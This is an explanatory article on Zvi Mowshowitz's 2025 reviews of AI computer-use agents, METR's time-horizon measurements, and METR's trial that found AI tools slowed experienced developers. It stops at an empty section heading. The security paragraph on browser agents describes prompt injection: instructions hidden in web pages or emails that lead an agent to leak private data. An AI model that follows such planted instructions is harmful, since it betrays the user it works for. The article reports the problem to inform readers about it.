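# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI agents, coding tools and productivity evidence in 2025

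## The newsletter and the computer-use agents of 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence weekly. In 2025 AI companies began selling agents to the general public. Mowshowitz reviewed the prominent ones, forecast how useful they would become, and commented on evidence from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do autonomously.

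The newsletter covers AI in two formats. Numbered weekly roundups collect the news, and Mowshowitz had reached number 165 by late April 2026. Single-subject posts cover one product, paper or dispute, though a big release can fill several, as the model Claude Opus 4.7 did with three. In both formats, Mowshowitz quotes at length from company announcements, users' first reactions on social media and critics, adding his own comments in between. When he covers a product, he repeatedly asks whether anyone has a reason to use it. This method is fast and includes a lot of disagreement, but it also draws on people who try new AI tools on the first day and post about them, so it reflects the views of enthusiasts more than those of the average customer.

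An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. The programmer Simon Willison defines agents more briefly as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop as a person does, by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A coding agent reads, edits, runs and tests the code in a software project while a person directs it or reviews the results. Cursor, which comes up often in writing from 2025, is a code editor with built-in AI chat and an AI agent.

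Mowshowitz's newsletter had already covered, in *On AutoGPT*, a 2023 program that turned the model GPT-4 into a prototype of a self-directed agent. In 2025, a large company put such an agent on sale and proposed that people use it to book dinner.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which Willison noted cost $200 a month. OpenAI's technical announcement, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), describes the model behind it. When a user typed a request, Operator opened a browser on OpenAI's servers, took a screenshot and passed it to the model. The model wrote out its reasoning about the next step, using earlier screenshots and actions, and then produced a click, a scroll or some typing. Operator then took a new screenshot, and the process repeated until the model judged the task complete or needed something from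 the user.

Operator did everything through the screen, so it needed no API, an interface that lets programs exchange data directly, and could in principle use any website a person could. OpenAI built the model by combining GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that strengthens behavior that leads to success.

OpenAI also required the user to step in at several points. Operator requested confirmation before submitting an order or sending an email, and the user took over the browser to enter passwords and payment details. On email sites, the agent paused unless the user kept watching. The model declined bank transactions. In the launch demonstration that Mowshowitz described in his post on Operator, the user requested a restaurant table for two at 7:00. The restaurant had only 6:15 and 7:45 available, so the agent stopped and let the user choose.

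OpenAI published scores on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Setting | Operator's model | Best earlier result | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Full operating systems | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Offline copies of shops, forums and similar sites | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Live websites, mostly simple tasks | 87.0% | 87.0% | no figure |

The model's big improvement was in controlling a whole computer. On the web, where Operator worked, it only matched or slightly beat earlier agents built specifically for browsing.

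In repeated trials from the same announcement, Operator created a shopping list in a to-do app ten times out of ten but found a suitable house on Redfin three times out of ten. Its search for a London concert hall succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the prompt spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in three of ten when it did not. Reliability depended heavily on the website and on how much the user already knew about it.

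Mowshowitz also cited Operator's error rates from the system card, OpenAI's document on the product's safety testing. Operator made an error on 13% of standard tasks, and on 5% of tasks the error was serious, such as an email to the wrong person. Confirmations cut both rates by about 90%, to roughly 1.3% and 0.5%. A person who delegated one task a day would run into a serious error about every 200 days, instead of every 20 days without confirmations. However, someone has to be there to read each request. Mowshowitz accepted that confirmations would reduce the time saved, but thought users should then avoid important mistakes at least as well as they would on their own.

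### The January forecast

Mowshowitz had not yet had time to test Operator himself, and the early reports he collected were mixed. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, could not get it to book a train on Amtrak's website, though others replied that they could not do it on the first try themselves. Olivia Moore gave it a photograph of a bill, and it handled the payment up to the card details. A developer who posts as Sully found that it often missed buttons by a few pixels, and thought writing a script would be ten times faster than watching it click.

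To place the product, Mowshowitz laid out five stages that a tool like this passes through:

1. It does nothing, or nothing useful.
2. You could use it, but it is easier not to.
3. It is worthwhile for some tasks if you have put in the work to learn it.
4. The benefits come without that work, and then build.
5. It lets you do things you could not do before, which "changes everything".

Mowshowitz put Operator mostly at stage 2, on the edge of stage 3. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access, predicted that in less than a year "many of us" would be using an updated version for many ordinary tasks. Mowshowitz agreed and forecast at least stage 4 by the end of 2025. He added that stage 5 would not surprise people paying close attention to AI.

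He then narrowed "many of us" to a large portion of those who already used language models regularly, since most people would not be paying attention. He expected this group to use agents often for such tasks. He also predicted that if he booked a flight late in the year, he probably would not search for it in the old way.

A commenter on Cowen's post, under the name Dilber Washington, made the pessimistic case. The commenter argued that clicking through web pages is inherently slow, and that a direct connection through an API would be much faster for the most popular uses. The model was also still a neural network that made unpredictable errors, so people couldn't trust it to buy groceries, let alone flights. They would therefore use it only for unimportant tasks, which they wouldn't have the patience to do this way. The commenter compared it to a life-size robot that slowly makes toast,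 which is impressive, though you might as well make the toast yourself.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful about the technology, but not about 2025. He expected a decade of agents, because he thought ordering a delivery was a long way from being a virtual employee. Mowshowitz replied "Fair enough", which seems slightly at odds with a forecast of stage 4 by December. The two views are compatible if agents can run useful errands years before they can do an employee's job.

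Mowshowitz answered the bear case with the example of grocery shopping. Husbands, children and Instacart shoppers also make mistakes, and people still send them to the store. With an agent, he argued, the effort of checking makes the tool pointless at first but shrinks with use. You start by letting it fill the basket and checking the contents before you pay. After five correct orders you only glance at the total, and by the eleventh or twentieth you don't look at all.

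Mowshowitz's argument is weak if errors strike at random on 13% of tasks. An agent would then get five orders right in a row about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), so five correct orders would be little reason to stop checking. A user who stops reading the confirmations also loses the 90% reduction that came from reading them. The argument is stronger if errors cluster by website, as OpenAI's trials suggest they did. An agent that succeeds at a task three times in ten will almost never succeed five times running, so a streak does help separate the tasks it usually fails from those it can handle.

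A reader raised a different objection under the post, that checking a basket someone else has filled is also work, and less pleasant than filling one yourself, because you have to make all the decisions at once. This objection applies to the first few orders, which determine whether people keep ordering this way.

### Manus and ChatGPT agent

The next agent to draw wide attention was Manus, which a Chinese startup released in preview in March 2025 and offered for screening résumés, planning trips and analyzing stocks. Fortune (2025) reported that its co-founder Yichao Ji called it "truly autonomous". In the weekly roundup of Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz called the episode the "Manus Marketing Madness" and saw very little in the product, which he described as a Claude wrapper, meaning that it was built around Anthropic's existing model. He granted in the subtitle of the newsletter's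 separate post on Manus that it was "in two ways, a sign of things to come".

Ball agreed about what Manus was made of but disagreed about how good it was. In Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*, he described it as a combination of Claude and Alibaba's Qwen models with open-source software around them and no deep technical breakthrough, but still judged it better than the American computer-use agents he had seen. On the podcast ChinaTalk, he reported that Manus had booked the Amtrak ticket on its first attempt. One booking is a small sample, but Operator had consistently failed at the same errand. This suggests that some of what Operator lacked was in the software around the model, which a small company could supply. Meta later announced that it would buy Manus at a reported valuation of more than $2 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. By June 2026, Meta had separated the two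 companies' operations again, and Manus's early Chinese backers were trying to buy it back.

OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July. The launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), describes a single model with a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a terminal, and connections to services such as Gmail. OpenAI had noticed that many requests to Operator were better suited to its research tool, deep research, because they mainly required reading.

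The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, ran nearly the same grocery test on Operator and ChatGPT agent. In June, Operator misread "Bananas (5)" as 15 bananas and added items that were not on the list. Even after Lee corrected the list, it put only 13 of 16 items in the cart. In July, ChatGPT agent got 15 of the 16, missing the onions. It also stopped at the login page because a safety monitor did not recognize that the store's login ran through the website of its parent company, Kroger, but one sentence from Lee fixed this. Lee expected the remaining faults to disappear within months but still doubted that people would want the product. They would have to tell the agent which peanut butter they like, and writing down every such preference takes longer than choosing the groceries themselves.

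Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. He thought the agent was a substantial upgrade but did not see much to do with it. In his one serious attempt, he asked it to repair formatting that broke when he moved posts between platforms. It "failed utterly", dropping elements in random places even with a template to copy. He had not found a task where it beat o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and he attributed this partly to his own lack of skill with it. He still had comparison shopping and plane tickets on his list of things to try.

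Some users were happier with the new agent. Aldo Cortesi, who had found Operator useless, saved $80 when it compared prices and filled a cart. A reviewer at Every, a technology publication, had it go through 1,300 emails and many posts in about 15 minutes and write a report on customers' complaints. The second task is real work, but it is mostly reading and summarizing, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent can run errands on websites.

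### Browser agents and the fate of the forecast

In the autumn, agents began running in the user's own browser. On October 21, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a browser with ChatGPT built in, and Anthropic had an extension called Claude for Chrome. This removed an obstacle that had led Mowshowitz to give up on ChatGPT agent. He explained in *Cloud Compute Atlas* that starting a new cloud session, waiting for it and watching it work used up the time the agent was supposed to save. A local agent would let people experiment until they learned what it was good for.

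He then admitted that he had Claude for Chrome but "basically never" tried to use it as an agent. It had done some transcription and a little spreadsheet work, and had almost fixed his formatting problem. He found most other tasks easier to do himself, which is almost exactly how stage 2 is worded.

Mowshowitz comes close to conceding the case against computer-use agents in one exchange in the post. A user praised Atlas for finding the ten cheapest well-rated hotels near the center of Paris. Mowshowitz pasted the same request into ordinary ChatGPT, which had a plug-in for Booking.com, and got his answer in 30 seconds. This result fit Dilber Washington's January prediction that direct connections would beat clicking for popular errands.

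Security was the other problem. Unlike ordinary mistakes, it weakens the argument that users can relax their checking. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that an agent reading it will follow them, perhaps by sending out private data. OpenAI's model had caught all but one of these attacks in an early internal test, but Mowshowitz warned in January that the defense was not robust, and in October he still called the problem unsolved. Twenty good grocery orders are some evidence of how careful the agent is, but not of whether a stranger has planted instructions on the next page it reads. The user therefore has to keep watching, and as Mowshowitz wrote, the time saved on simple tasks "gets given back by worries about security".

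Others who tried Atlas that week described the same limits. Willison compared its agent mode to a first-time computer user learning the mouse, and thought the main defense against prompt injection seemed to be the user's vigilance (OpenAI's head of security published a fuller account of the defenses the day after launch). The blog post *I'm pretty leery about "AI Browsers"* (2025) reports a success: the agent clicked "Not interested" on enough Facebook ads and suggestions to clear the feed. That chore was tedious, repetitive and harmless if it went wrong, and few chores meet all three conditions. The blogger would not trust such a browser with a bank login or even an email login.

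The January forecast was too optimistic about everyday web errands. Ten weeks before the deadline, its author, who tests AI products for a living, was at stage 2 for most purposes and stage 3 for a few. He still considered online shopping the most likely killer application and still urged everyone to experiment more. That advice belongs to stage 3, since at stage 4 people are supposed to benefit without the effort. The evidence consists of individual reports, and a survey of regular users might have found more unreported adoption than he saw. But in July he said he was not seeing reports of people using the agent for much, and the autumn posts do not describe a change. He was right that the agents would improve quickly, as Lee's grocery shopping shows, but he overestimated how much of the problem was their error rate.

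Agents were more useful for coding. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, written in early 2026, says its author could work productively with Claude Code without looking at the code only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That doesn't make a forecast about ordinary tasks such as buying groceries and booking flights correct, but it does mean that "the year of the agent" described 2025 more accurately for programmers than for shoppers.

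By late 2026 OpenAI had retired Operator and deprecated Atlas. It labels its ChatGPT agent announcement outdated and directs readers to newer products. Computer use is now one of several abilities of general-purpose agents, including Claude Code, which can control a browser.

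## METR's time-horizon measurements and how Mowshowitz read them

In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that this length had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. METR wrote that if the trend continued, within five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described the method in a paper that they later revised and retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

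METR calls its measure the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Human time measures the difficulty of the task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours. METR reports on the page where it posts new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

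### How the measurement works

METR first assembled 170 tasks of very different lengths from three collections: 97 varied software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, seven research-engineering problems that take eight hours each, and 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

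METR then timed people on the tasks. Its staff did the shortest ones, and it paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, METR ran each model about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. For each model it fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

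p(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives 50%.

A hypothetical model with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 60 minutes, or about 12 minutes.

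METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 207 days in the revised paper (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

METR is more confident in the slope of this line than in any single horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's score together. Forecasts also depend mainly on the slope. In an example from the paper, models start at the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and take 4.8 years to reach tasks of one month, or 167 working hours. Halving all the horizons would add about 0.6 years to that estimate, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

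### Mowshowitz's first reading

Mowshowitz made the graph the headline of his weekly roundup of March 20, *AI #108*. He summed up the seven-month doubling with "Yikes." He said the graph showed the length of coding task a model can do "on its own before crashing and burning", and noted that it covered only coding, not computer use or robotics. As a baseline scenario, he wrote, the trend "gets really out of hand rather quickly".

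Most of the item consists of other people's reactions, and several of them used the trend line to predict dates. The forecaster Peter Wildeford extended it from one-hour tasks to day-long tasks in 2027, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that it would take about eight years to reach year-long projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the graph was probably the most important piece of evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He expected each doubling to take about 10% less time than the one before, and from that he made a quick calculation that AGI would arrive in 2028.

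Under Kokotajlo's assumption, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d months. That is 70 months if the first doubling takes seven months, but only 40 if it takes four. In early 2025 nobody could say whether seven or four months was closer to the truth. Models from 2024 and 2025 seemed to be improving faster than the long-run trend, but Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from those years. Kokotajlo said his reasons for the assumption were theoretical and owed very little to the recent uptick.

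Mowshowitz passed on these forecasts without adding a date of his own, but he did take a position on whether the trend applied outside coding. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had objected that AIs could not act as coherent agents at other work, such as handling the logistics of a happy hour, even for short sprints. Mowshowitz replied that agents in other fields were starting to stay coherent for longer, though "for now unreliably". He presumed that a model able to stay coherent on long coding tasks must be able to do so elsewhere, given proper prompting and supporting software.

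METR's follow-up work supports part of this. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different absolute levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model that could complete long coding tasks could still fail at short tasks of other kinds. In July 2025, for example, ChatGPT agent could not fix the formatting of Mowshowitz's posts, while the best models were completing coding tasks of an hour or two about half the time.

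### Succeeding half the time

Mowshowitz introduced the graph as showing the tasks at which AIs can "reliably succeed", but METR had plotted the tasks at which they succeed half the time. Later in the same item, Wildeford warned that agents still struggled to do even simple tasks reliably.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. tdo (2025) shared these figures on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*.

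METR replies that the 80% horizon doubles almost as fast, every 204 days, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. This is a good defense of the trend, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to delegate a task today. The invented model with the 60-minute horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds. Mowshowitz stated the practical rule in the same roundup, when discussing Manus: "Below a certain threshold of reliability you're better off doing it yourself."

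A regular user can do somewhat better than a 50% success rate implies, because failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks it reliably completes can delegate those with more confidence, much as Mowshowitz had imagined for grocery orders.

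### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

Wildeford also doubted that programming was representative. AI could do some one-hour programming tasks, he wrote, but not an hour of therapy or of making PowerPoint slides. METR's tasks are tidy even for programming. A program scores the result, no other people or agents take part, the environment rarely changes unless the agent acts on it, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically, so METR was testing agents on the work that companies can most easily train them to do.

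To measure the effect of this tidiness, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or a changing environment. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. For tasks of equal length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. However, on tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

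That is decent evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing the trend, at least over the range METR could test. None of its tasks was as messy as writing a paper, and the trend could be different for tasks like that. METR also reports that in later work, agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

Another difficulty with the human times is that the contractors were new to the code. METR gave contractors and three models some real issues from one of its own software projects. On the four issues where it timed both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. In 30 runs, no model managed to add simple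 comments across ten Python files, a job that took a maintainer less than five minutes.

If the same ratio held everywhere, a five-hour horizon would correspond to only 17 to 60 minutes of a maintainer's work. That estimate is probably too low. The sample was only four issues, and they required background knowledge, whereas METR designed its main tasks to need little. But METR accepts the basic point, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. The difference matters for the experienced developers whom AI slowed down in METR's trial that year, since they knew their code well.

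### The models of 2025

METR added new models to the graph throughout 2025. In January 2026 it expanded its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated some of the horizons. It published the old and new figures together (METR, 2026). The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|
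| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 (48–235) | no estimate |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 (59–252) | no estimate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 (81–411) | no estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

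These figures predate a correction that METR made to its calculations in March 2026.

The best horizon grew about fivefold in nine months, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have given growth of about 2.4 times. The people in Mowshowitz's roundup who expected progress to beat the trend were more accurate than the skeptics, at least on coding. In that roundup, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had predicted that GPT-5 would score above the trend line if it could use a lot of computing power per task. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the line reaches about 95 minutes by August, and GPT-5 scored 138 minutes even in METR's ordinary tests. Its confidence interval includes both numbers, so GPT-5 alone is weak evidence of faster progress, and the whole set of models is better evidence. For models released since 2024, METR calculated a doubling time of 109 days on the original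 tasks and 89 days on the enlarged set.

The longest horizons rest on very few tasks. The original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The enlarged set had 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. This is why the first interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to 21 hours. The problem had worsened by early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, but did not take the exact number literally. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

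In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks took people, including failed attempts and guessed durations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

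Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore easier than it looks on the graph. The growth during 2025 was above that range, which makes its speed more impressive.

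By then the graph was famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will be a big deal. ErnestScribbler links to Mowshowitz's newsletter for the phrase "the most important chart in the world". But the journalist Derek Thompson reported that Sydney Von Arx, who worked on the original paper, said "people are reading too much into the graph".

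### The November 2026 update

On November 9, 2026, Mowshowitz wrote about timelines again in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The post responded to a separate METR report estimating that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full RSI possibly less than a year away. He concluded that "we are running out of time," though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

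METR updated the time-horizon graph eleven days later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that the abilities needed for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Newsroom America gives the earlier graph's doubling time as four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. A seven-month doubling time would give a little over threefold.

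Wildeford's date for day-long tasks was 2027, but Opus 4.6 probably reached them in early 2026, if a day means eight working hours. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months from that model's 12 hours, it would reach one working month around the middle of 2027, about two years before the central estimate of mid-2029 in METR's paper. The wide interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate could move this date by several months either way.

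The new tests also included work that calls for judgment, and the models did less well on it. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones. In March 2025, Mowshowitz had asked how ability on long coding tasks could fail to carry over to other work. Twenty months later, that ability carried over only partly, even within AI research.

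## The July 2025 trial that found experienced developers slowed down

In its time-horizon tests, METR had AI agents work alone on prepared tasks. In early 2025 it also tested whether AI tools helped skilled programmers with their ordinary work. In July, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the tools made the programmers slower. The programmers had expected the tools to save them time, and still believed afterward that they had saved time.

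### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI on that task. This made the study a randomized controlled trial, so researchers could attribute a difference in outcomes to whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on changes that reviewers requested.

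When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. METR paid for Cursor subscriptions and trained each developer in a half-hour call.

Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a weakness of earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts even when developers get no more done, for example by writing wordier code.

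### The result

Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as a percentage change in expected time:

S = E[completion time with AI allowed] / E[completion time with AI forbidden] − 1

A negative S is a speedup and a positive S is a slowdown. If AI halved the time, S would be −50%. They estimated it with a regression that adjusts for how hard each task was:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

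Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. The effect is S = e^β − 1. Adjusting for F matters because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Dividing the average time for AI-allowed tasks by the average for the others gives a slowdown of 34%, while the adjusted estimate is 19%.

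METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. The table applies each figure to a task that takes 120 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a 120-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
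| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 143 minutes (122 to 167) |

The interval nearly reaches zero, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. It is much more certain that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Even at the favorable end of the interval, developers who thought AI had saved them 24 minutes on such a task had lost about two minutes.

Newman (2025) argues in *Not So Fast* that the obvious objections do not explain this gap. Developers who ignored the AI, or who secretly used it on forbidden tasks, could have hidden a speedup but not caused a slowdown. Developers might have worked extra hard without AI to outdo it, but that effort should have faded as the novelty wore off, and the results showed no such change. Inaccurate timekeeping did not matter much either, since the slowdown on tasks with usable recordings was 25% by recording length and 24%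 by the developers' own figures.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that this part of the analysis was speculative, because a trial of this size cannot reliably compare small groups of tasks.

One cause of the slowdown was that developers were too optimistic about AI, which helps explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down. Another was that they knew the code well. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew how to do, and one maintainer of a specialized part of a project said there was "no way" an agent could do better.

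The projects were also large and complex, and developers reported that the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and starting again by hand.

The last cause was knowledge that nobody had written down. A maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because it keeps the program compatible with old data, but a model given only the code may remove it.

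The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. But prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work took more time than this saved. Developers also spent more time idle.

### Mowshowitz's reading

Mowshowitz responded in *On METR's AI Coding RCT* (randomized controlled trial). He conceded that "the haters" of AI coding tools were right about the headline result. He called it "highly virtuous" to run such a trial and publish a counterintuitive result that went against METR's interest, even though AI skeptics would probably quote it misleadingly.

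Mowshowitz's best guess was that two things together caused the slowdown. Mature projects that developers understand deeply are "close to a worst-case scenario" for AI tools, and most of the participants had little experience with tools like Cursor. The first point largely agrees with METR's own account. He added that developers had to divide up their work before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't adapt the tasks to the tool. He also noted that hourly pay made it tempting to let the AI run and not work very efficiently in the meantime. Becker and colleagues had considered paying per task, but thought this might lead developers to split up their tasks or lower their standards.

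Mowshowitz also shared an account by Quentin Anthony, the participant with the best result, a 38% speedup. Anthony blamed the others' poor results partly on repeatedly prompting AI in the hope that it would solve the problem, and partly on getting distracted while it worked. Mowshowitz agreed with all of this but thought none of it seemed "enough to explain the result". Individual results are also very noisy. METR's estimate for another participant ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, so Anthony's figure is weak evidence that his habits were better.

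### The dispute over experience

The argument Mowshowitz took most seriously came from Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, who called METR's analysis "wildly misleading". By his count, only one of the 16 developers had used Cursor for more than a week, and that developer was about 20% faster with AI. He concluded that the trial had measured people learning a tool and showed almost nothing about people who already knew how to use it.

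David Rein, one of the paper's authors, answered that seven of the developers had more than 100 hours of experience with language models and seven more had between 10 and 100. He thought it was fair to call that moderate experience. METR had also looked for signs of learning and found that leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made no real difference, and that the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor.

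Shear then traced their disagreement to how much experience carries over between talking to ChatGPT while programming and using Cursor. He thought using Cursor well was a different skill, so experience with one would help little with the other. METR's researchers expected it to help much more.

Mowshowitz agreed with Shear that the skills were different, but he thought the lack of improvement still needed explaining, since people on a steep learning curve should improve quickly. He could see the question "going either way", though by the end of the post he was "somewhat convinced" by Shear. He wanted a replication with more experienced users before drawing strong conclusions.

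In reply to Mowshowitz's post, one reader pointed out that people use "steep learning curve" in two senses. Mowshowitz meant that people improve quickly, whereas Shear seemed to mean that improving is hard. If improving is hard, Shear should expect 50 hours to pass without progress. Another reader suggested that developers get better results from AI by preparing their project for it, for example by writing down its conventions in a file that the model reads. In the trial, time spent on this would have made the current task look slower, so developers had a reason not to do it.

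A statistical consultant to METR argued against the view that inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. Fourteen of the 16 developers had rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end, and METR staff who watched the recordings thought they used it reasonably well. The self-ratings are weak evidence because the developers had just misjudged whether the tool was helping them. The consultant's stronger point was that expert forecasters predicted a large speedup even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before, when the true share was 44%. If inexperience was enough to turn a large benefit into a loss, almost none of the experts predicted it.

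Shear's most striking fact no longer holds, because a second developer told METR after the paper appeared that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including them lowered the estimate for people with more than 50 hours of experience from a speedup of roughly 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle whether experience helps, but the trial no longer directly supports Shear's explanation.

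### What self-reports can support

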